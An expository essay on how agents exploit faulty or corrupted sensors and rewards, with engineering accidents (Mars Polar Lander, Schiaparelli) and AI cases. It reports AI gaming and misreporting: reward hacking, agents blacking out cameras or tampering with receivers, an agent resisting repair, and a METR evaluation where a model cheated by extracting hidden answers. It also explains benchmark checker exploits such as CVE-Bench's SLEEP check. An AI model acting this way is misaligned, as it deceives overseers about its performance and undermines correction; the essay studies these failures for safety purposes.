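The common distinction between deliberate corruption and accidental misspecification is roughly right about the sensor but less clearly right about the agent, because the causal path from action through Θᴼ to reward requires no understanding on the agent's part. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to follow such a path, and they quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that competence often precedes comprehension.

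A stricter meaning would require that the agent changed its sensor in order to get the reading. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that applies to programs. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob could get the money without a fire, he would not start one, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen.

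The full definition compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative policy π̂:

E_π[total utility] ≤ E_π̂[total utility, with the outcomes Y fixed as π would cause them]

If the inequality holds, and if it fails for every smaller set of outcomes and circumstances, then the agent intended the outcomes Y.

Parking in the side street earns the GPS car an observed reward of 7.29, and driving to the destination earns it 3.49. If the receiver were guaranteed to show the destination from the third step onwards, wherever the car went, driving to the destination would also earn 7.29. The inequality then holds, so the car intended the false reading. Guaranteeing the bug's presence changes nothing, because the bug is present whatever the car does. Driving to the destination still earns 3.49, so the inequality fails and the car did not intend the bug. Ward and colleagues prove more generally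 that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under all its policies.

If the car can trigger the bug by restarting the receiver, and does so, it intended the bug as well as the false reading, because it would have had no reason to restart the receiver if the bug were guaranteed to occur anyway. But an agent can also deliberately seek a false reading without having corrupted anything. Corruption differs from misspecification in that the agent intended the change to the sensor.

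Intention in this sense also depends on what the agent believes. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle in that way, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else. Like Louis, the misled car in the side street was mistaken about its situation. It intended to reach the destination. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* treats such mistakes as much simpler failures than an agent's interference with its own reward, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

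Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the diagram must contain a causal path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. They also prove a weaker converse, that any diagram with such a path can be given probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome. For example, an office robot might unplug a security camera because it needs the socket to charge. If its reward also happens to rise when the camera goes dark, there is a path from its action through the camera to its reward, but the robot may not have unplugged the camera for that reason. A second socket would stop a robot that only needed to charge from unplugging the camera, but it wouldn't stop one that intended the blackout.

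Ward and colleagues turn this into a behavioural test that doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs or goals. The experimenter fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues apply the test to an experiment that di Langosco and colleagues ran with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. In the tomato grid, one could make all the plants look watered from every cell and see whether the agent still heads for the bucket.

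That would be better evidence about the language models than their scores are. In another of the grids, where the hidden measure favours an agent that doesn't avoid being switched off, Çağatan and Zhao found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well for the wrong reason. Its recorded reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that switches it off for an item to collect, and had walked onto it on purpose.

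The test's result matches the agent's intention only if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains from the change. An intervention can also change more than the outcome it is meant to hold fixed. For example, GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user. It seems more likely that the added sentence drew GPT-4's attention to the text's subject. Similarly, an agent given an unexplained guarantee about its readings might respond to the oddness of the guarantee.

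### The reward does not show where the fault is

A designer who discovers that the car earns full reward in the side street will naturally want to know which component is at fault. The reward record can't answer this. Compare a car with a faulty receiver and a correct reward function with another that has a sound receiver and a reward function that wrongly lists the car park as a destination:

| Position | Reading from faulty receiver | Correct reward function | Reading from sound receiver | Faulty reward function |
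|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Destination | 1 | Destination | 1 |
| Car park | Destination | 1 | Car park | 1 |
| Elsewhere | Actual position | 0 | Actual position | 0 |

The two cars get the same reward at any given position, so each route earns the same total in either car. A planner that knows the reward for each position chooses the same route in both, and a learner that uses position and reward receives the same training.

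Any observed reward f(s) that depends on the state can come from a perfect sensor and a reward function that assigns f(s) to state s. It can also come from the correct reward function R* and a sensor that, in state s, reports another state whose correct reward is f(s), provided that every value of f is one that R* assigns to some state. No amount of reward data, however precise, can distinguish these two explanations.

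In the boat race, stepping back and forth over one tile earns points because the reward function gives 3 points for each arrow tile the boat enters clockwise and deducts nothing for going back. The points would be the same with a sensible reward function, which also deducts 3 for each arrow tile entered backwards, and a sensor that fails to register backward movement. Only the program code shows that the error is in the reward function. In Everitt and Hutter's other real example of a reward function error, an agent playing the game RoadRunner let its pursuer kill it at the end of the first level, apparently to avoid the harder second level. There too, the rewards alone would not show whether the scoring or the input was at fault.

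Comparing the reward with an independent measure of performance shows that something is wrong, but not where the fault is. In another of the grids, an agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut over a forbidden tile, but only if a supervisor is present. The hidden measure deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. GPT-5-mini scored 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden measure. Its observed score was also far above its hidden one on the tomato grid, but there the cause was a blocked view rather than a reward function that omits a penalty.

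In the car with the faulty reward function, the log shows the car park's coordinates next to a reward of 1, so anyone who knows the destination can spot the error from the log alone. In the car with the faulty receiver, the log shows the destination's coordinates next to a reward of 1, just as it would after a successful trip. To find that fault, someone has to establish where the car was by other means.

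### What a repair removes

If a fault exists before the car sets out, engineers can find it in advance. The search may be laborious, but the fault doesn't change while they look. Once they have fixed the receiver in the side street, driving there no longer makes the car appear to have arrived.

Inspection before deployment doesn't help in the same way with corruption. Engineers who test the surveillance cameras will find that they work, because the agent hasn't tampered with them yet. If the engineers repair the cameras later, they remove only one way for the agent to black out the footage. The agent still gets more reward when it sees less crime, whether because there is less crime or because the cameras are dark.

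In the GPS model, suppose engineers have repaired the receiver, so the car's best remaining option is to actually drive to the destination, which is worth 3.49. If the car can also spend 5 steps interfering with the receiver so that it shows the destination's coordinates from then on, that is worth 0.9⁵ / 0.1 = 5.90. If the engineers block this method and another takes 8 steps, the car uses that one, which is worth 4.30. It drives to the destination only when every remaining method takes more than 10 steps. The better the car is at finding such methods, the more of them the engineers have to block, which is why Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable.

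Improving the rest of the reward process doesn't remove the incentive either. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that evaluates simulated futures with its current reward function, so it gains nothing from rewriting that function or altering the reward signal. It can still gain from altering its observations, because the simulated futures consist of actions and observations. Similarly, Leike and colleagues note that an agent that profits from a faulty reward has no incentive to correct it, whereas one that performs badly because conditions have changed can earn more by becoming more robust.

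An agent that benefits from a faulty receiver also has a reason to prevent the repair, so the contrast between the two kinds of fault is not absolute. Although the defect began as misspecification, the rewarded car might hide it from a mechanic or drive off before the appointment, if it is able to. The engineers keep their advantage only while they can repair the receiver without the car interfering, which is easiest before they switch the car on.

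## Machines that were misled by a wrong reading

The misled car in the GPS example has the right goal and updates its beliefs correctly. It still stops in the side street, because its model of the receiver is wrong.

### One false reading, then ten

Suppose the car gives a probability of 10% to being at its destination. When it is there, the receiver shows the destination's coordinates 99% of the time. According to the car's model, the receiver shows them only 0.1% of the time anywhere else. The reading then shows the destination, and Bayes' rule gives

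0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.991

Now suppose that in this particular street the real false-arrival rate is 20%. The correct figure is

0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.355

So the car is 99.1% sure of something that has a 35.5% chance of being true. In this street, one such reading would justify 99% confidence only if the car were already about 95% sure. The starting probability can also be wrong, and *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) shows that a small error in it does not always lead to a small loss.

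The obvious precaution is to take another reading. In the car's model, each reading of the destination multiplies the odds of having arrived by 0.99 / 0.001 = 990, so after two readings the car calculates a chance of about 1 in 109,000 that it is mistaken. If false readings really occurred independently, with a 20% chance each time, the correct probability of having arrived would rise to 73% after the second reading and 93% after the third.

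But many faults persist. Suppose that on one visit in five the receiver picks up a signal reflected off a building, and then shows the destination for as long as the car stays there. The first reading still justifies 35.5% confidence that the car has arrived. Later readings add no support, because whatever caused the first false reading also causes the rest. After ten readings the correct figure is 33%, slightly lower because the receiver would fail to show the destination about one time in a hundred if the car had arrived. The car, however, calculates that its chance of being mistaken is about 1 in 10²⁹.

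The car's false confidence also outlasts the fault. If the reflection disappears after ten readings and the receiver starts to show the side street, the car needs 15 accurate readings in a row before its confidence drops below 50%. A POMDP can represent a lasting fault, but only if the modeller includes the fault in the state.

### Four accidents

The table gives the state, the reading, the assumption and the action in four real accidents of this kind. The first row describes the probable cause, because no data from the descent exist.

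| Case | State | Reading or estimate | What the design assumed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | On its parachute at about 1,500 m, unfolding its legs | A leg has touched the ground | Two contact readings in a row mean contact | Shut off its engines at 40 m |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Hanging under its parachute, kilometres up | Maximum rotation rate, later an altitude below ground | A sensor at its limit shows the true rate | Dropped its parachute and stopped its thrusters at about 3.7 km |
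| Hakuto-R Mission 1, 2023 | Kilometres above the Moon | Altitude zero | A radar altitude far from the estimate means a faulty radar | Descended slowly until its fuel ran out |
| *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | Drifting off its planned track | Positions on the track | The receiver's positions come from satellites | Steered on and ran aground |

### A touchdown signal at 1,500 metres

Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. It was not designed to transmit during its descent, so a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, had to work from designs, tests and code. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) names a premature engine shutdown as the probable cause and says there is "little doubt" about it, though the board could not rule out others, such as damage to the heat shield or ground too steep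 to land on.

The lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and registered a touchdown when any one of them showed contact in two consecutive readings.

The second reading protects against an isolated glitch, but the false signals here came from the jolt of the legs unfolding and could last long enough to cover both readings. In tests on several sets of legs, JPL found average durations between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths, the result depends on when the signal starts, and a 12-millisecond signal has about a one-in-five chance of covering two readings. Engineers also unfolded the legs of a similar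 lander, built for a 2001 mission, twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg gave a false signal of 25 milliseconds or longer.

This is the same mistake the car made with the reflected signal, but it happened within milliseconds. Requiring more readings would hardly have helped. A 33-millisecond signal can cover four readings, so the software would have needed five to rule it out. Five readings span 40 milliseconds, and up to 10 more milliseconds can pass between contact and the first reading, which uses up the entire 50.

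The false touchdown signal did no harm at first, because the software could not act on it until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, about a minute later. By then the legs had stopped shaking and the sensors correctly showed no contact, but the software had stored the earlier signal in a variable and never cleared it.

At 40 metres, the software checked the sensors one last time. It would reject any sensor that showed contact, since the lander was still in the air. The sensor that had given the false signal now read correctly, so it passed. The software had stored the false touchdown signal and now classed the sensor as healthy, so it shut off the engines. The check missed the error because it tested the sensor's current reading, while the shutdown relied on the stored one.

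The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4. For the 2001 lander, engineers added one line of code that prevents the error by resetting the stored value before each new pair of readings.

### Who knew about the false signal

False signals were normal for such sensors, and the engineers who tested the legs had seen them, but the people who wrote the software had not heard of them. Misspecification here depends on what the people who wrote the shutdown rule assumed, not on what others on the project knew.

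A system requirement prohibited the software from using the sensor data above 12 metres, a limit that engineers later raised to 40. Following this requirement would have avoided the problem, but whoever wrote the software's own requirements left it out. Even the original requirement did not mention false signals, so a programmer could not have known what it was for. Under a different requirement, meant to keep the processor's workload steady, the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere.

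An observation function is hard to test because someone has to put the system into the state in question. The engineers did this on 4 June 1998, when they unfolded the spacecraft's legs with the touchdown software running. The sensors were miswired because of an error in a drawing, so the software received nothing from them. The engineers corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again.

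JPL lists other missed chances to catch the problem. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal two weeks before the review of the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend that review. Another test simulated a sensor that always showed contact. The software rejected that sensor and used the others to land correctly. This gave the engineers some confidence in the check, although it could not catch a brief false signal.

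Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software satisfied them. The error came to light after the loss, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and later saw the engines shut down.

### Below ground at 3.7 kilometres

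Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, transmitted data during its descent on 19 October 2016, so investigators could follow the error from one calculation to the next. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), who was ESA's inspector general and chaired the inquiry, sets out the sequence in *ExoMars 2016*.

The parachute opened normally at 12 kilometres, and the craft began to swing about two and a half times a second. Its rotation sensor reached the highest rate it could measure and raised a flag. Lakdawalla (2016) quotes an ESA statement that this lasted about one second, longer than expected. While the flag was up, the software treated the craft as turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was really swinging back and forth. The software calculated the craft's orientation by adding up its rotation over time, so its estimate ended up wrong by about 165 degrees and had the craft almost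 upside down.

A saturated sensor gives the same reading for every rate at or beyond its limit, so it cannot distinguish between those states. The flag correctly indicated this to the software, which picked one of the states anyway.

The error had no visible effect until the radar came on, almost a minute after the parachute opened. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) had already reported that the radar measured distances correctly. The software converted each distance along the radar beam into an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the craft's angle from the vertical. That cosine is close to 1 for a craft hanging upright, but it is −0.97 at 165 degrees. A real altitude of 4 kilometres therefore became about −3.9, and the software had no check for impossible altitudes.

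One check correctly failed when the radar and the motion sensors disagreed for more than five seconds. The software then accepted the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the craft could not land without it. Tolker-Nielsen notes that no step in this procedure checked the other input to the altitude calculation, the craft's orientation. In terms of Bayes' rule, the software gave its orientation estimate a probability of 1, which no evidence can lower.

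The software's altitude reading was now far below the level at which the craft should release its parachute, so the software released the parachute and started the thrusters two seconds later. The thrusters were to stop when the craft's energy, a combination of altitude and vertical speed, fell below a set value. By a rough calculation, the false altitude of about −3.6 kilometres, instead of 3.7, gave a potential energy of about −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at the speed of the eventual crash, the kinetic energy was only about 11,000. The total was far too low, so the thrusters stopped as soon as the control logic allowed.

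According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the lander's thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the craft switched on its equipment for use on the ground. It fell for about 34 seconds and struck Mars at around 150 metres per second.

The tests before launch also missed this fault. ESA could verify the whole landing only with a computer simulation, and a simulation built on the designers' assumptions is unlikely to reveal that one of them is wrong. Its parachute model left out sideways movement and other disturbances as the parachute filled. The test bench for the electronics included a real rotation sensor, but engineers could not give it motion to measure as part of a simulated landing.

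### A rejected altimeter and a silent receiver

The lunar lander Hakuto-R Mission 1, built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed in April 2023 after its software discarded correct altitude readings. As the lander descended over the rim of a crater, the ground beneath it dropped away, and the altitude measured by its radar jumped. The software rejected the jump as too large to be real, ignored the radar and continued with its own estimate. When that estimate reached zero, the lander was still kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly, as if about to touch down, until its fuel ran out and it fell.

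Schiaparelli's software accepted correct radar readings but misinterpreted them, while Hakuto-R's software rejected correct radar readings. In both cases, two sources of information disagreed, which showed that at least one was wrong but not which. Each lander's software resolved the conflict with a rule set in advance, and the rule gave the wrong answer that day. Trusting the radar more would have saved Hakuto-R but not Schiaparelli, whose software had already accepted the readings.

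The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is the closest real counterpart to the GPS car. The cable to its GPS antenna came loose on a voyage from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating positions from the ship's heading and speed. It gave only a small indication of the change, and the crew did not notice. The autopilot treated the calculated positions as satellite fixes and steered by them. Wind and current, which the calculation left out, pushed the ship sideways until it ran aground near Nantucket.

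The autopilot steered to keep the displayed position on the planned track, and the displayed position came from the ship's own heading and speed. The display would therefore have shown the ship close to its track wherever the current had taken it. An officer who checked it every hour would have seen the same reassuring result each time. If the officer had assumed that the errors were independent, those checks would have justified near certainty that the ship was on track, although together they gave no more information about the drift than a single check did.

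### How much sensor error a fixed policy can bear

These investigators worked backwards from a crash, whereas Kraske and colleagues analyse the effect of sensor error in advance. Most earlier work starts with a known range of possible errors and looks for a policy that copes with all of them. Kraske and colleagues start with a given policy and calculate how much error it can tolerate, because designers often cannot say how wrong their model might be. One of their examples is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose designers derived its policy from an approximate observation function.

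Let Z₀ be the assumed observation function and V(Z₀) the value of the policy if it is correct. The designer chooses the largest acceptable loss, Δ. The answer is the largest δ for which

V(Z₀) − V(Z′) ≤ Δ

holds for every observation function Z′ whose probabilities all lie within δ of those in Z₀. The condition has to hold for the most harmful Z′ in that range, so it is convenient to imagine an opponent who picks it. The paper follows the custom of calling this opponent "nature".

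In the fixed variant, which the paper calls "sticky", nature chooses one wrong observation function and must keep it. In the history-dependent, or "non-sticky", variant, the error can also depend on what has happened so far. Because this gives nature more freedom, the tolerable δ is never larger than in the fixed variant, and the designer can usually treat it as a cautious estimate.

In the paper's example, a rover can reach its target through a corridor that may contain sand or by a longer route. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 0.1 for taking the longer route. The rover can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. It measures grain size and then texture, both imperfectly, and enters the corridor only if the combination looks passable.

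Suppose the sand is large and angular, and therefore impassable. If the rover gets the size right and the texture wrong, it sees large, smooth sand, drives in and gets stuck. If it gets both wrong, it sees small, smooth sand and takes the longer route, so the second error offsets the first. In the fixed variant, nature must use the same texture error rate whether or not the size measurement was correct. In the history-dependent variant, it can raise the rate after a correct size measurement and lower it after a wrong one.

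To put numbers on this, assume that all four kinds of sand are equally likely, that each measurement is wrong 2% of the time, and that there is no discounting. These figures are invented, but the rewards and the rules for the sand are those of Kraske and colleagues. The rover misjudges the corridor when exactly one of the two measurements is wrong. If that happens with probability P, the value of the policy is

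½ × 0.9 × (1 − P) + ½ × (1 − 0.1P) = 0.95 − P/2

With 2% errors, P is 3.9% and the value is 0.930. A rover that measures nothing and always takes the longer route gets 0.9, which is a sensible lower limit. The policy stays above this limit as long as P is at most 10%.

| Lowest acceptable value | Tolerable δ, fixed error | Tolerable δ, history-dependent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
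| 0.8 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

In the first row, an error rate of just over 5% instead of 2% is enough to make the measurements worthless. The two variants hardly differ there because the two measurements are rarely wrong at the same time. They differ more when the designer accepts a lower value and larger errors are involved.

### Finding the limit

Robust Interval Search relies on the fact that if a policy fails at some δ, it also fails at every larger one. This is because a larger δ allows every observation function that a smaller one does, and more, so the worst case can only stay the same or get worse.

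The method can therefore find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. For the rover with fixed errors and a lower limit of 0.9, it tries 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the policy fails each time. The policy passes at 0.031, so the limit lies between 0.031 and 0.0625. After ten trials, the interval is 0.0322 to 0.0332. The method returns the lower end, where it has verified the guarantee.

Working out the worst case at each trial takes the most computing time. Kraske and colleagues consider policies with a finite memory, represented as a set of nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the next reading determines which node follows. They prove that when the error can depend on the history, the worst case can be worked out from the current node alone. This makes the computing time polynomial in the size of the problem. For fixed errors it can grow exponentially, because a single choice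 of error has to apply at every node. They report that the method scales to problems with tens of thousands of states.

A designer who uses such a figure should check which errors it covers. Under the definition, a reading that has zero probability in the assumed model also has zero probability in every alternative. If the GPS car's designers assumed that the receiver never shows the destination from anywhere else, no value of δ covers the case where it does so from the side street. Nor does any value cover a touchdown signal at 1,500 metres if the designer gave that signal zero probability. The analysis measures tolerance to errors in the probabilities of readings the designer already thought possible, but the two Mars landers received readings that their software's designers had not expected at all in those states.

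A lasting fault also deviates from the model more than its average rate suggests. If the assumed false-arrival rate is 0.1% and the real one is 20%, the deviation is 0.199. But if the reflected signal persists, one false reading guarantees another, and the deviation rises to 0.999. Even the history-dependent variant covers this only with a δ of nearly 1. The modeller can avoid needing such a large δ by adding the fault to the state, but that again requires anticipating the fault.

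### Policies that were not looking for the error

In this analysis, the policy receives no reward for false readings, and the four accidents are similar. Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs at 1,500 metres because the landing sequence required it, and it received no reward for a touchdown signal at that height. A fault did damage only if the machine happened to encounter it in the ordinary course of its journey.

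A tolerance calculated for a policy developed without the faulty sensor does not carry over to one that is trained or planned with that sensor and scored by its readings. Suppose engineers had searched through thousands of landing programs in a simulation that reproduced the sensor fault, and kept those that registered a touchdown soonest. The search would have favoured programs that unfolded the legs early and hard, because this triggered a false touchdown reading, even though the fault itself was unchanged.

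## Optimisers that were rewarded for a wrong reading

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a search of this kind that Robert Feldt ran by accident in 1997. He wanted software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the controller slows the aircraft by putting pressure on the drums. Feldt used digital evolution, in which a computer scores many candidate programs in a simulation, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats the process. He expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

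When the force on the aircraft was too large for the computer to store, a bug in the simulator made the recorded value roll over to zero, much as a four-digit counter goes from 9999 to 0000. A low force earned a high score because it meant little strain on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Controllers that braked violently enough to trigger the bug therefore got a perfect score for low force.

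The force was enormous, but the reading was zero, and the search was maximising a score that depended on the reading. This is a false arrival like the car park if the zero was used only in the score. If the simulator had also used it to move the aircraft, the simulated force really would have been zero, and the fault would have been in the physics. But an aircraft with no force on it doesn't stop, and Feldt's controllers seemed to stop aircraft efficiently, so the zero probably affected only the score.

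Lehman and colleagues file the case under "unintended debugging", alongside several faults that were in the physics itself. In one of them, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures, and some twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up in the simulator's step-by-step approximation of motion and pushed the creatures through the water at impossible speeds. Sims's speed measurement was correct, since the creatures did move that fast in the simulation. The fault was in the transition function, so this isn't observation-function misspecification.

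GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order. The test had accurate information about the output, so the error was in the scoring. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received full marks. This is observation corruption, although the candidate was only the product of random changes. In a third project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. The reading of zero processor use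 was accurate, but it was a misleading observation because it left out that the programs never finished.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show that such cases occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Walking without leaving the desk

Players of the mobile game Pokémon GO hatch eggs by walking, and the game uses GPS to measure how far they walk. A phone's GPS position drifts a little even when the phone is still. Game Informer (2017) reported that this drift let players slowly accumulate kilometres at home, and that an update was meant to stop it. The article's writer admitted to hatching one or two eggs this way.

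Here the state is a stationary phone, the reading is a series of wandering positions, and the players are maximising recorded distance. This is misspecification in the strict sense. It is the case most like the GPS car, because both use the same sensor and reward travel. The players correspond to the rewarded car, since they know they haven't moved.

Errors in position point in all directions and tend to cancel out, but errors in distance add up because a distance can't be negative. Suppose a phone on a desk appears to jump 10 metres away and back once a minute. Its average position is nearly right, but the game could record 1.2 kilometres of travel every hour. Designers who tested only position accuracy might easily miss this.

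Some players learned where the error was largest. BGR's *How Some 'Pokemon Go' Players Are Hatching Eggs Without Even Moving* quotes one who sat at a different desk every day and noticed that "some spots are great for walking me in circles". The update did not end the practice. More than four years later, in September 2021, Automaton's *Pokémon GO player moves to high-rise apartment and can now hatch eggs* described a player who no longer had to go out to hatch them. According to Dexerto's *Pokemon Go trainer finds exploit that hatches eggs without moving*, the player lived on the 34th floor and appeared in the game to be wandering all over the city. These are players' own accounts, and nothing in them suggests that anyone rented a flat in order to exploit the drift.

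### Reward models that watch a robot

No simple sensor can detect whether a robot has tidied a table. Engineers increasingly use a vision-language model instead, which is a network trained on images and text. The model scores how well camera images match an instruction, and this score serves as the reward.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang and colleagues tested such rewards in three computer games. The agents received written instructions, and an extra reward when the model judged that recent images matched the current instruction. In Minigrid, a game about finding objects in a series of rooms, a standard learning algorithm scored 24.9 without the extra reward, 12.4 with a model that looked at a single image, and 19.4 with one that looked at a short sequence. The extra reward also lowered its score in the other two games. In one, Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards across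 large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs.

In Crafter, a survival game, about 98% of the reward models' positive classifications on a test set had been correct, but agents trained with them scored 9.4 and 10.8, compared with 16.8 for agents trained without them. False rewards probably account for only part of this drop, because the written instructions were also poor and didn't cover, for example, what to do when a zombie attacks.

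Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model in Montezuma's Revenge with simulated ones that could read the agent's true position from the game, to isolate the effect of false rewards. All the agents in the table also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The middle column measures how quickly they collected reward over all of training.

| Reward for following instructions | Learning speed (higher is better) | Success rate |
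|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Also pays a little for getting near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Also pays for later steps before earlier ones are done | 0.051 | 16.7% |

In the last condition, agents kept heading for the exit door without the key that opens it. Completing all the steps would still have earned the maximum total reward, so the best policy had not changed. The false rewards trapped the agents in this behaviour before they found that policy.

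The first row is also an extreme case of false negatives, since an agent with no instruction reward misses every reward it should receive. It still reached the exit every time. Huang and colleagues compared the two errors more directly by either removing a percentage of the correct rewards or adding a false reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of places on the map. The false rewards again did more harm. The comparison is not quite fair, because a map has many more places than targets, so the same percentage creates many more false rewards than missing ones. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks, in which true rewards are very rare, may exaggerate the effect.

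More recent work has found the same problem in robotics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model. The rewards rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares how often different reward models rate the robot as successful with how often it actually succeeds. With general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, most failures combined high perceived success with low true success. The paper's own model, also called SOLE-R1, more often failed in the opposite way, giving rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. General-purpose models also produce false negatives. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot pulled a drawer open, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it 2 out of 5.

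A false reward is harder to notice when true performance also improves. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot policy fine-tuned to open a particular drawer, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. The first figure alone would normally count as evidence that the reward model works. When the same training used the simulator's own signal for a completed task, only the success rate rose. A second reward model produced the same pattern as Robometer, and the effect also appeared on a physical robot.

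### Checkers that pass an empty answer

Automatic checkers test whether language-model agents have succeeded at tasks such as booking flights, writing code and looking for security holes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks of such tasks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged the outcome.

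In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. Similarly, in WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, a language model judges replies to questions that have no answer, and it marks an empty reply as correct.

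KernelBench tests short programs for graphics processors by running them on random numbers, but it never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory. A program that fails on other shapes can therefore pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that Lange and colleagues had reported from an automated search, and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

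CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications, contained the clearest case of agents appearing to reach a goal they hadn't reached. In one type of attack, the attacker tells the database to pause if some condition is true, then uses the delay to infer whether it is. The checker looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log. But the word appears in the log even if the command never runs, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This inflated the results by 32.5 percentage points. Another check recorded an attack as successful if anyone contacted a forbidden server. The agent was supposed to trick the web application into doing this, but it could reach the server directly over the same network. Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug because agents passed this check so consistently.

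Faulty sensing can also make an agent appear to do worse than it did. OSWorld's checkers locate parts of web pages by their position in the page's code, and websites had changed since its designers wrote the checks. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in one section, where the benchmark understated one leading agent's performance by 28 percentage points.

A more recent evaluation shows how much it can matter whether evaluators count doubtful passes. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often got its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited, which METR calls cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.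 In others its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
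| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The first is too low if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly, and too high if METR failed to detect some of the cheating. The second has such a wide interval because excluding the cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of rival models.

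METR was only measuring the model, so its results don't show that training had rewarded this behaviour. The behaviour also doesn't produce a wrong reading in the narrow sense, because an answer copied from hidden code may be correct. The test then scores it correctly but doesn't show how the model got it. Whether such a pass is false depends on what the designers meant to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, makes the same point about right answers reached by faulty reasoning.

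### Why search makes rare faults common

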